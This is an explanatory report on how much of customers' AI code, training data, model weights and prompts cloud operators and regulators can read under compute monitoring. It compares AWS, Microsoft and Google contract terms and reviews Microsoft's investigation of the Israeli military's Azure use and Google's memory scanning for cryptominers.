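# Confidentiality of customer code, data and model weights when AI workloads are monitored

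## Who can see what on a rented or owned accelerator

AI workload monitoring means checking what kind of computing job runs on AI chips and how much computing power it uses. Researchers and some governments want it used to enforce rules on the most powerful AI systems. Companies that rent out the chips already do some monitoring to bill customers and keep machines working. The same chips hold program code, training data, models and the messages people send to those models, all of which the chips' users want to keep secret. How much of this a monitor could read depends first on who operates the machine.

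### Chips, models and jobs

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, mostly to multiply large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how data centers organize accelerators. Several accelerators sit in one server, or node, with an ordinary processor (CPU) that assigns them work. Fast network links join nodes into a cluster, and a data center houses the clusters and supplies power and cooling. In 2024, developers trained the leading models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

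A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training feeds the model a large dataset and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Fine-tuning continues this process from already trained weights, using a smaller, more specialised dataset. Inference runs the model on a prompt to compute an output, without changing the weights. Each of these jobs is a workload.

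### One job from upload to output

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records, using nodes rented from a compute provider. It sends its code, its records and the starting weights over the internet, and encryption in transit keeps anyone along the route from reading them. The provider then stores the files, and encryption at rest keeps them unreadable if someone steals a disk. Encryption at rest gives much less protection against a party who controls the keys.

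When the job starts, the CPU loads the program, decrypts the files and copies the data batch by batch into the accelerators' memory. The accelerators compute on plaintext, so code, records and weights stay unencrypted in memory while the job runs, and any software with enough privilege on the node can copy them. Confidential computing, which runs the job in hardware-protected memory, is meant to prevent this. A job that spans many nodes also sends intermediate results across the cluster's internal network, where anyone who can tap the links can read them unless the job encrypts that traffic.

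The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, to storage. The GPU cloud company CoreWeave tells its customers to do this regularly, because nodes fail and CoreWeave replaces them. Several copies of a model may therefore exist before anyone has used it.

Once the company deploys the model, users' devices send encrypted prompts to the server. The server decrypts each prompt, the accelerator computes an answer, and the server encrypts the answer before sending it back. Between decryption and encryption, the prompt and answer are in plain text on the server. If the service logs them, they also stay on disk afterwards.

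### Four ways to run the job

| Arrangement | What the operator runs | What the operator can technically reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal rental | The network, and often the system image and drivers | Network traffic; memory and disks too, if its software has high privilege on the node |
| Virtual machine | A software layer beneath the customer's system | Memory and disks, unless the design shuts staff out |
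| Managed model service | Everything, including the model | Weights, prompts and outputs, unless the design shuts staff out |
| The developer's own hardware | Everything | Everything, but operator and developer are one company |

"Bare metal" means that the customer's software runs directly on the physical server. Heim and colleagues describe the customer as responsible for all the software, while the provider keeps control of the network. In practice, the provider can control more than that. CoreWeave supplies the operating-system image, the GPU drivers and the control software that schedules jobs, while the customer brings the workloads and the data. Each node also has a second, smaller computer on its network card, which runs CoreWeave's own software in isolation from the main processor. According to CoreWeave, this computer starts the node over the network, filters traffic and exports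 logs and metrics. CoreWeave also says that its clusters include CrowdStrike security software by default.

A company that writes the operating-system image can, in principle, read whatever is in memory, even on a server sold as "bare metal". This access is limited largely by policy. CoreWeave undertakes to access customer data "only as needed for critical operations".

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The provider runs software called a hypervisor, which divides a physical server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. On a conventional hypervisor, an administrator of the physical server can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, designed its Nitro system to prevent this. AWS says Nitro has no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read encrypted storage. Maintenance staff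 can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which exposes customer data. As a result, they cannot debug subtle faults on the affected machine and must work with the customer to reproduce them on separate hardware.

AWS makes the same claim about AI chips. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that no employee can reach data that customers send to a GPU or other accelerator on Nitro machines. All of this is AWS's description of its own product. Blocking access is a stronger assurance than a rule telling staff not to look, because it also stops careless and dishonest employees. But AWS builds and updates the system, so customers still rely on AWS to keep that access blocked.

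In a managed model service, the customer sends prompts to a model that the provider runs and gets outputs back, without renting a machine. Amazon's version, Bedrock, offers models from several vendors, including Anthropic. The provider's systems hold the vendor's weights and must process each prompt in readable form. The vendor may see neither the prompts nor the outputs. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each vendor's models run in a dedicated account that the vendor cannot enter.

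According to the same support article, Bedrock does not store prompts or outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives a more qualified account, in which staff have no access except to detect misuse and child sexual abuse material. For some models AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what an automatic filter has flagged.

A developer that owns its accelerators has no outside operator, so its secrets are exposed mainly to its own staff and to intruders. Insiders are also a concern on rented machines, and AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* gives customers instructions for locking their own administrators out of sensitive machines. But owned accelerators are the hardest to check independently. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer acting as its own compute provider has an incentive to collude in false reports, and they suggest whistleblower schemes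 or direct inspection by the regulator.

### The parties, and companies that play several parts

A question typed into a company's chat assistant can involve several organisations. The end user writes the prompt. The customer, here the company behind the assistant, has bought access to a model from a model vendor, which may run it on a compute provider's machines. The end user usually has no contract with the compute provider and may not know which one it is. The chip maker does not normally see the job, but its drivers, code libraries and tools for reading the chip's performance counters run on the node. A regulator runs nothing on the machine and relies on what the others report or what it finds by inspection.

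One company often holds more than one of these positions. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is the clearest example in 2026. Its stock-market filing, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), describes training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while renting capacity at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic will use all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Google, itself a cloud provider and model vendor, is also a SpaceX customer. It agreed to pay $920 million a month (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google*, 2026) for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs (TechRepublic, *Google-SpaceX $30B Compute Deal Raises Cloud Buyer Questions*, 2026). By November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) put such rentals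 at more than half of SpaceX's income.

These deals put a developer's work on machines that a direct competitor operates. Measurements such as how many accelerators a training run uses, and for how many weeks, are useful to a competitor, though they would be harmless if a neutral provider held them. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) presumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk alone would decide what counts as harm. A provider that intends to judge its customer's conduct has a reason to want more information about that conduct than billing requires.

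### What exposure would cost

Code and training methods are trade secrets. A developer may spend years finding out which model design, data mixture and training settings work, and a competitor who reads the code learns this without running the failed experiments. Heim and colleagues therefore want security to cover a model's architecture, algorithms and training data as well as its weights. Part of a secret can leak without anyone opening a file, because a job's size and how its activity varies over time hint at its design.

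Model weights concentrate more value than code or data. Heim and colleagues estimate that the largest workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, yet the resulting weights are easy to move. One trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over 13 minutes. A thief can then run the model without paying for it, or retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice by provider and customer together stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Any monitoring system that can read weights gives those hackers another way to steal them.

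The personal data in training records and prompts belongs mostly to people who are not party to any of the contracts. In prompts, users write about their health, work and families. Heim and colleagues expect the privacy problem to stay manageable because the largest workloads come from a small number of corporations, and because laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals far more than companies. Their reasoning applies to records about the corporation, such as its bills and accelerator hours, but not to the contents of the workload, since a single corporate inference job may carry the prompts of millions of people.

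### Why anyone wants to classify workloads

Some AI rules apply only above a certain scale. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A regulator that relies on developers' own reports cannot easily tell when one is missing or false, but compute providers are a second source of information. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could use billing records and telemetry, most of which they already hold, to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the computing power used. But checking which data went into a model would currently require looking directly at the customer's code or data.

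In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list classifying and verifying workloads among the unsolved problems in their field. They also warn that hardware built to monitor the largest developers could be used to surveil legitimate users of the same chips.

### Ability, permission and duty

Arguments about monitoring often conflate a party's ability, permission and duty to read the material, though each can exist without the others. A party has the ability if the hardware and software give it any way to read the material. It has permission if a law or contract allows it to do so, and a duty if a law or contract requires it to.

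The bare-metal provider that supplies the operating system has access that its stated policy largely forbids it to use. On Bedrock, what AWS is permitted to see depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can use Claude Opus 4.8 with nothing stored, but to use Claude Fable 5.2 it must normally agree that AWS may keep its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have staff review them. Bedrock also still has an older setting that authorises sharing content with the model vendor, although AWS now states that it shares none. The security research firm Securosis had earlier criticised AWS over data sharing in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, arguing that customers had chosen Bedrock precisely because vendors never saw their data.

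A provider's duty to inspect or hand over customer data is usually imposed from outside, and it extends only to what the provider can access. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts. Microsoft could comply because it had access to them. If a provider cannot read a workload, a government cannot compel it to hand over the contents, which is one reason Heim and colleagues favour confidential computing for customers who distrust a foreign provider. Confidential computing also stops a provider from inspecting code or training data for a regulator, unless the customer's hardware can prove the relevant fact without revealing the rest.

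## What cloud contracts promise about customer content

Most cloud customers rely on a contract to keep their provider out of their files, because the provider usually retains some technical means of access. The three largest providers, AWS, Microsoft and Google, all accept limits on what they may do with the code and data that customers bring. They accept fewer limits on the records they make while running the machines, and workload monitoring depends on that difference.

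### Which document governs

A cloud contract consists of several documents. The customer agreement sets the general terms, and a data processing addendum adds detailed rules for handling data. A privacy notice covers account and usage information, and an acceptable use policy lists what customers must not do. Many services also have their own terms.

If two contract documents conflict, the provider's order of precedence determines which one applies. AWS (2026) gives the terms of individual services priority over its customer agreement. Google (2025) ranks its data processing addendum first, above even a signed order form. Microsoft (2025) ranks its data protection addendum above the rest of the customer's agreement but below any privacy terms it writes for a specific product. One account can therefore have different levels of confidentiality for different services. For example, if a company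 rents virtual machines from AWS and also uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, the general promise covers its machines, but looser retention terms apply to its prompts.

Providers revise these documents often. Microsoft (2026) lists the November 2026 edition of its addendum as the latest. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), the May 2026 edition kept the earlier limits on use and the terms on police demands. An older edition can still apply, because Microsoft uses the terms in force at purchase or renewal for the whole subscription.

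A provider's rules for changing its contract affect how easily it could introduce workload monitoring. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately. Google usually gives cloud platform customers 30 days' notice. It may not loosen its restrictions on processing personal data in customer content through an update unless the law requires the change or the addendum expressly permits it. Microsoft would have to wait for renewals, although it may attach new terms to new features. It may also modify or withdraw a product in a country whose government imposes a requirement that does not apply to businesses generally, which could include a law aimed only at compute providers.

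The comparison below also covers Microsoft's Product Terms for its online services and Google's (2023) privacy notice.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | "Your Content": software and data sent to AWS, plus "any computational results" | "Customer Data": all data, including software, provided through the service | "Customer Data": data that customers "provide for processing" |
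| Permitted use | "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" | Providing the product, including repairs and security; some business statistics | Only what the data processing addendum allows |
| Checks for abuse | No express right to review content | "automated classifiers" on AI services | Review of content when investigating a possible violation |
| Notice of legal demands | Yes, unless notice would break the law or an order | Yes, with a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it | "commercially reasonable efforts", with wider exceptions |
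| Usage records | Privacy notice for account details; no category for telemetry | Statistics for billing, planning and reporting | "Service Data", with a broad list of uses |
| Changes to the terms | On posting | At renewal, except for new features | Usually 30 days after posting |

### Whether code and weights count as content

A confidentiality promise protects only what its definition of customer content includes, and these definitions were not written mainly for model training. AWS has the clearest wording for it. "Your Content" includes software, data, text and images that the customer or its users transfer to AWS, and the computational results they derive from that material by using the services. This covers training scripts as software, datasets as data, and the weights from a training run as computational results, even though nobody uploaded the weights.

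Microsoft defines Customer Data as everything the customer provides through the online service, "including all text, sound, video, or image files, and software". This clearly covers scripts, datasets and any weights the customer uploads. It applies less clearly to new weights, because the customer's program computes them on Microsoft's machines. The customer can argue that it provides them to Microsoft each time the program saves a checkpoint to Microsoft's storage. The argument is weaker between checkpoints, when the newest weights exist only in memory. Microsoft's Product Terms settle a similar question for its generative AI services by classifying a model's outputs as Customer Data.

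Google's notice describes Customer Data as what customers provide for processing. In April 2023, according to its change log, Google updated the definition in its terms to deal with derivative data, the natural category for newly trained weights. Google's promise about access may not cover all code, because it names only Customer Data, and several clauses, including the one on ownership, mention "Customer Applications" separately. But an uploaded script is probably both, since it is a file the customer provided and part of an application. Unpublished code should also count as Confidential Information, which in Google's terms includes information that people would normally consider confidential in the circumstances.

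Facts about a job are harder to classify as customer content than its files are. AWS's definition does not naturally include power readings, the number of accelerators in use or the hours they ran, because the customer neither sent this information to AWS nor derived it from its data. The other two definitions do not naturally include it either, though it may be commercially sensitive.

### What the provider may do with content

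AWS promises not to access or use customer content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. "Necessary" limits AWS to what the task requires. But AWS does not define "maintain or provide", and customers cannot easily check how its engineers interpret the phrase.

Microsoft defines "to provide" broadly. The term covers delivering the product's functions and preventing, detecting and repairing problems. It also covers keeping products up to date and improving their reliability, quality and security. Microsoft could therefore argue that it may examine content to make a service more secure even when nothing has gone wrong. Microsoft may not use content for advertising, user profiling or market research unless the customer instructs it to.

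Specialised GPU clouds make similar promises. CoreWeave promises to access customer data only as needed for "critical operations", which sounds narrower than either of the promises above. The strength of this promise depends on whether "customer data" includes weights that exist only in memory, and on who decides which operations are critical.

The exception for abuse investigations is the closest to workload monitoring. Google reserves the right to investigate any potential violation of its acceptable use policy, a low threshold, and the investigation "may include reviewing Customer Applications, Customer Data or Projects". In the same terms, Google promises to process Customer Data only in accordance with its data processing addendum and for no other purpose. Because the addendum takes precedence, its clause on the customer's instructions determines how far Google's right of review extends.

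Google could widen this exception without changing its wording. If it added unreported large-scale training to its list of forbidden uses, it could review a customer's applications and data when it suspected such training. Google does change this list, and ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, part of a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded in October 2026 that Google had extended its use restrictions to cover AI agents.

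The providers have written more specific exceptions for AI services. Google runs automated safety tools on its generative AI services and may log prompts when the tools detect a possible violation. Microsoft may run automated classifiers on its AI services to find breaches of its acceptable use policy and its AI code of conduct. Microsoft's right to do this applies to "Microsoft AI Services", so it may not cover a customer's own model on a rented virtual machine.

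AWS's customer agreement does not expressly allow AWS to review customer content for abuse. AWS may suspend a customer that it reasonably considers a security risk or possibly fraudulent. To search that customer's files for evidence, AWS would have to show that the search was necessary to maintain or provide the service, or point to a right in the terms of a particular service.

A provider may also want an outside company to do the checking. Microsoft calls an outside company that processes customer data on its behalf a subprocessor. Until May 2026, it gave customers at least six months' notice before a new one gained access. PPC Land reports that the period is now 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions, though customers can keep such a subprocessor switched off until six months after the notice. The shorter period could apply to safety evaluation tools, according to PPC Land.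 A customer that rejects the new subprocessor can cancel without penalty only if it gives written notice before the notice period ends. If the product is part of a suite, the customer may have to cancel the whole suite.

### When a government asks

All three providers will hand over content when the law requires it. AWS's contract limits this exception to complying with "the law or a binding order of a governmental body", so an informal request from an official is not enough. But AWS may terminate the agreement to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an informal request could still lead AWS to drop the customer.

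Microsoft's terms on disclosure are the most detailed. When an agency demands customer data, Microsoft will first try to redirect the agency to the customer. If the law compels Microsoft to disclose the data, it will promptly notify the customer and provide a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids this. Microsoft also promises not to give any third party "direct, indirect, blanket, or unfettered access" or the platform's encryption keys.

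These limits apply to what Microsoft calls Processed Data, which includes Customer Data, personal data and anything else Microsoft processes for the service that is the customer's confidential information under their agreement. A log of accelerator hours could qualify. Microsoft might then be free to keep the log for its own use but not to give it to a regulator voluntarily. A live feed of such logs to a regulator would also conflict with the promise on blanket access, but a report on a specified job would be easier to reconcile with it.

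Google promises to make commercially reasonable efforts to notify the customer before it discloses confidential information, and to comply with reasonable requests about opposing the disclosure. It need not do either if it determines that doing so could obstruct a government investigation. Google can therefore withhold notice in some cases where no law requires it to, while AWS and Microsoft promise notice unless the law prohibits it.

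Whether monitoring is voluntary or compulsory therefore affects what the contracts allow. Under a voluntary scheme, a provider would normally need the customer's consent or an existing exception to read content for a regulator. If a statute required the same reading, the legal exception in all three contracts would cover it, so they wouldn't need to be renegotiated. The customer might pay part of the cost. AWS can charge customers for lawyers' fees and staff time when it responds to subpoenas connected with third-party claims about their use of the service.

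### The looser terms for usage records

Google uses a separate name, Service Data, for the records it generates. These include account details, payments, settings ("including resource identifiers and attributes"), and technical details of use, such as operational status, crash reports and performance metrics. Google uses these data to run and improve its services, recommend products, detect abuse and security risks, and meet legal obligations. It applies algorithms "to recognize patterns in Service Data" and combines the data with information from its other products. The tracker ConductAtlas still quoted the clause on pattern recognition in 2026.

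Workload classification is a form of pattern recognition. Google could justify training a classifier to separate training from inference using performance metrics on several grounds in the notice, including abuse detection and service improvement. Google does not sell Service Data, but it will share them outside the company when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with law or an enforceable government request. It may also share them to investigate violations of its agreements or to protect the public from harm, as far as the law permits.

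Customer Data and Service Data are not always easy to separate. A resource identifier can reveal an unannounced model if an engineer names a cluster after it. A crash report may contain lines of code or fragments of data that were in memory when the program failed. Google excludes Customer Data from Service Data, so this code and data should keep the stricter protection given to Customer Data. In practice, that depends on how well Google's software separates them from the rest of the report.

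Google also defines Service Data as personal information. A log that links a named engineer to a job clearly qualifies, but a server's temperature may not relate to any person, in which case the notice neither authorises nor restricts its use. Privacy terms generally have the same gap, because they protect people and the secrets in a training run belong mostly to companies.

Microsoft is stricter about usage records. Its customers authorise it to compile aggregated statistics from usage logs, and to calculate statistics related to Customer Data, "without accessing or analyzing the content". It may do this only for billing, staff and partner pay, internal planning and financial reporting. The list does not include reporting large training runs to a regulator, so Microsoft would need a legal duty, the customer's instruction, or an argument that the reporting was part of providing the product.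 These limits apply to customer content and personal data, so they may not cover a reading taken from a machine if it contains no personal identifier. Business records of this kind can support an investigation without anyone reading customer content, as they did in Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

AWS's agreement has the largest gap. It separates "Your Content" from "Account Information", meaning names, contact details, billing information and similar material that customers supply when they open or manage an account, and telemetry is in neither category. The confidentiality clause protects AWS's confidential information from disclosure by the customer, but the agreement has no equivalent clause protecting the customer's. A customer that wants its accelerator hours or power profile kept secret therefore needs a separate written term.

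How long a provider keeps its records determines what a later investigation can find. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Privacy*, Google keeps most Service Data for up to 180 days, the same figure as in the 2023 edition of Google's notice. That edition allowed more than a year for some security and abuse records, and typically at least five years for payment records. A regulator that asked about a training run eight months after it ended might therefore find billing records but no performance metrics.

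### Five acts of monitoring

The table lists five checks, from least to most intrusive, and shows which ones the contracts allow. It assumes that the provider performs each check on a rented machine, without the customer's consent or a legal order.

| Act | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a bill | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Logging power draw | No breach | No breach | No breach |
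| Sampling performance counters | Probably no breach | Depends on the purpose | Probably no breach |
| Scanning memory | Breach, unless necessary to run the service | Breach, unless for repair or security | Breach, unless the addendum permits it |
| Opening a training script | Breach, unless necessary to run the service | Breach, unless for repair or security | Breach, unless the addendum permits it; Google claims a right of review for suspected violations |

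Every provider must measure use in order to charge for it, so a bill can reveal how much computing a customer bought. For example, a customer that pays $7.2 million at $3 per accelerator-hour has bought 2.4 million accelerator-hours, enough to run 1,000 accelerators for 100 days. The provider breaks no promise by calculating this, but Microsoft's rule on confidential information may forbid sending the result to someone else.

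The provider can log power draw at the rack without accessing the customer's system. It owns the meters, pays for the electricity and must keep its circuits within safe limits. None of the three contracts treats these readings as customer content. The customer may still object if the provider analyses them to work out what the customer is building, but would have trouble finding a clause that forbids the analysis.

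**Sampling performance counters.** Performance counters inside a chip count events, such as the arithmetic instructions it has executed or the bytes it has read from memory. They measure how much work the chip does without recording the data it processes. A provider can justify sampling them as a way to find faulty or badly performing hardware. Under Microsoft's addendum, the totals for a job might count as statistics "related to Customer Data", which Microsoft may use only for the listed purposes. A provider can read the counters from its own layer of software without entering the customer's system. If it instead inserts a program into the customer's virtual machine, it may gain access to much more than the counters.

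**Scanning memory.** Memory holds code, data and weights in readable form, so a scan reads customer content even if it is automated and no employee sees the result. AWS promises not to "access or use" content and makes no exception for automated access. A provider could defend a narrow scan for malware that threatened the host as necessary to maintain the service. A scan to find out whether a customer was training a large model would be much harder to defend, because AWS can provide the machine without knowing that.

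A training script may state the model's size, its training settings and the location of its data, so a regulator could learn a lot from it quickly, but a leak could harm the customer. A cloud provider's engineer may read the script if the customer asks for help with a fault. Without such a request, AWS and Microsoft would have to justify reading it as part of operating, repairing or securing the service. Google could invoke its right to investigate a potential violation, subject to the addendum.

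Under all three contracts, a provider has considerable freedom to estimate how much computing a customer does, but much less freedom to find out what the customer computes. Measurements of the amount of computing can still suggest what is being computed, and the contracts offer customers little protection against such inferences.

### Promises, access logs and technical barriers

A provider is still able to do what it has promised not to do. If an administrator copies the memory of a customer's program, the program keeps running and the customer may never find out. Microsoft promises to report security breaches, including unauthorised access to Customer Data. But the company may not recognise a breach when an employee reads a file with a manager's approval, based on a mistaken view of what the contract permits.

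Compensation may also fall short. AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits and "the value of your content". If the customer in the billing example lost $50 million in profits because its weights leaked, it could not claim those profits, and compensation for any other losses would be capped at $7.2 million. Customers in the EU can recover more if AWS was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Google has a similar cap and also excludes lost profits, but it accepts unlimited liability for infringing the customer's intellectual property rights. A customer could argue that copying its weights infringed those rights.

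Operator-access controls add to the contract's restrictions on the provider's staff. Microsoft promises that its employees have no standing access to Customer Data in its core online services. An employee who needs access gets it for a limited time, for an appropriate purpose and under management oversight. These limits reduce casual snooping and the damage from a stolen password. Microsoft still decides whether to grant access, and its own managers supervise it.

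Google's Access Transparency logs show customers when Google personnel accessed their content and give a reason. An additional product, Access Approval, lets customers decide whether to permit that access. The logs do not block access, but employees who know that the customer will see an entry have a strong reason to behave. Google makes no entry when the law forbids it to tell the customer, and routine automated jobs that process content generally leave none either. An automatic scanner used for monitoring might therefore go unrecorded, even if an engineer's access to the same content would be logged.

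AWS's Nitro system is meant to go further by removing AWS's means of accessing customer content. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about it. This review is better evidence than AWS's own description, but it covers the design as it was then, and customers still have to trust that the machines they rent today match it.

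Regular audits partly address this. Microsoft commissions security audits at least once a year where the relevant standard requires them. It chooses and pays the independent auditors, and gives customers the confidential reports on request. If the reports cannot meet a customer's legal requirements, the customer may send in an accredited auditor at its own expense. These audits check whether the provider has suitable controls and follows them, but would not normally reveal whether someone read a particular customer's memory on a given day.

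Technical barriers of this kind affect some of the five acts more than others. Nitro's restrictions hinder AWS from scanning memory or opening a script that exists only inside the customer's virtual machine, but AWS can still read its own bills and electricity meters. A provider whose staff cannot access customer content can still tell a regulator how many accelerators a customer used and for how long. To learn what the job was for, it would have to ask the customer or infer it from usage records.

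## How cloud providers check for misuse under those promises

In 2025, Microsoft investigated whether Israel's military was breaking the company's terms of service. Its investigators used bills, internal documents and employees' messages, and did not open any of the military's files. To detect stolen computing power, Google Cloud searches the memory of customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency mining software, while AWS relies mainly on network and account records.

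### Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli military

In early 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to a later AP story in Fortune. After employees and the public raised concerns, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure, its cloud platform, or its AI technology to harm people in Gaza. It said it had also found no breach of its terms by Israel's defence ministry.

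Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. The statement did not mention the files that the ministry kept on Azure, which Microsoft had promised not to open.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner outlets published an investigation of those files. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian suggested that by July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of such surveillance.

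Nine days later, Microsoft opened a formal review in response to what it called "additional and precise allegations" by the Guardian. It gave the review to the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Leaked documents and human sources therefore prompted the formal review, after Microsoft's own earlier review of the same customer had found nothing wrong.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. Investigators had reviewed financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report. That evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith credited the Guardian's outside sources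 with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. He also wrote that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", which leaves open whether it would in other types.

Microsoft released its final account in June 2026, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft, the law firm and the consultants had never opened the ministry's content. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

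The summary announced five measures:

- stricter reviews before Microsoft signs contracts related to national security
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies as circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on those policies
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

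These measures are mostly meant to help Microsoft learn about a project from its own staff, or before the project starts. None of them gives Microsoft new access to customer content.

### What the business records could establish

Billing records can show how much data a customer stored, in which country and over what period. Such records cast doubt on the Israeli military's statement, made after the Guardian's report, that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft had itself found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

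The volume also rules out some innocent explanations. If 10,000 office workers each kept 50 gigabytes of documents and email, they would need 500 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the reported 11,500. But drone video, satellite images or backups of other systems could each take up that much.

Even if all the files were audio, their total size would not be enough to work out how many calls they contained, because the hours of audio depend on how much it is compressed. The reporters equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, which works out to roughly 128 kilobits per second, a common setting for music files. Older mobile networks compress speech to about 13 kilobits per second, at which the same space would hold nearly 2 billion hours. It would hold about 5 million hours of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second.

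Records of which AI services a customer uses can narrow down what it might be doing. A large bill for transcribing and translating speech, from a customer that also stores thousands of terabytes, would suggest recorded conversations. It would not show whose conversations they were, or whether the customer had collected them in bulk or under individual warrants, the distinction that mattered under Microsoft's terms. The customer's identity was also partly unclear. +972 Magazine noted that dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services and that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

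Emails and internal documents can fill some of these gaps, but only if employees know what the customer is doing and write it down. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and could easily have guessed the rest. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites an Israeli press report that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's activities. The subsidiary's head and several other managers have since left. Microsoft does not discuss these departures in its summary.

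Outsiders also have difficulty judging how strong the evidence was. In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and several other organisations asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The summary that followed is only a few pages long and does not identify the AI services involved.

Some evidence about the contents emerged later from a US criminal case. According to *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an account of court filings from October 2026 in the small news outlet The Yeshiva World, Israel's security agency Shin Bet told the FBI that it had lost access to original recordings of a suspect's phone calls. Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. If the account is right, the blocked services contained recorded calls, but the filings concern one man accused of taking part in the October 7 attack, so they do not show that the military recorded a whole population.

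The filings also illustrate a limit of acting without opening customer files. Microsoft could disable a subscription, but it could not separate evidence for a prosecution from recordings that broke its terms. The decision also may not have stopped the surveillance. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials told reporters the unit had expected the move and backed up its data. The Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to AWS. Berger, a legal scholar, warns that security agencies may avoid foreign providers if such cut-offs become common.

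### Scanning memory for cryptocurrency miners

Mining cryptocurrency means repeating a calculation an enormous number of times for a chance to earn new coins. It is rarely profitable at cloud prices, but it is profitable for a thief who breaks into someone else's account, because the victim gets the bill. When Google announced its memory scanner in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, it reported that intruders had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining.

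The scanner, VM Threat Detection, runs in the hypervisor, beneath the customer's virtual machine. Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes how it reads the machine's memory while the machine runs, without needing any software inside it. Malware on the machine therefore has little opportunity to switch the scanner off. The scanner checks the machine as soon as the customer creates it, then every 30 minutes. It collects the names of running programs, the processor time each one uses, readings from the processor's performance counters and information about the machine code that has run.

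The scanner also computes hashes of memory pages. A page is a small block of memory, and a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Identical pages have identical hashes, so the scanner can compare a machine's hashes with a list taken from known mining programs. This method detects only exact copies and may miss a modified mining program, so the scanner also searches memory for patterns typical of mining software. According to Google Cloud's *Execution*, a guide to one of the resulting alerts, these patterns include constants from the mining calculation, which are harder for a thief to remove.

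Google turns the scans on by default for customers of the Premium tier of Security Command Center, its security product. Customers can disable them entirely or for individual projects. They therefore agree to the scanning by buying the product, though their engineers may not realise that it includes a program that reads memory. Google has a financial reason to find miners quickly, because its *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lets customers request credits for mining costs that build up between the start of an attack and Google's notification.

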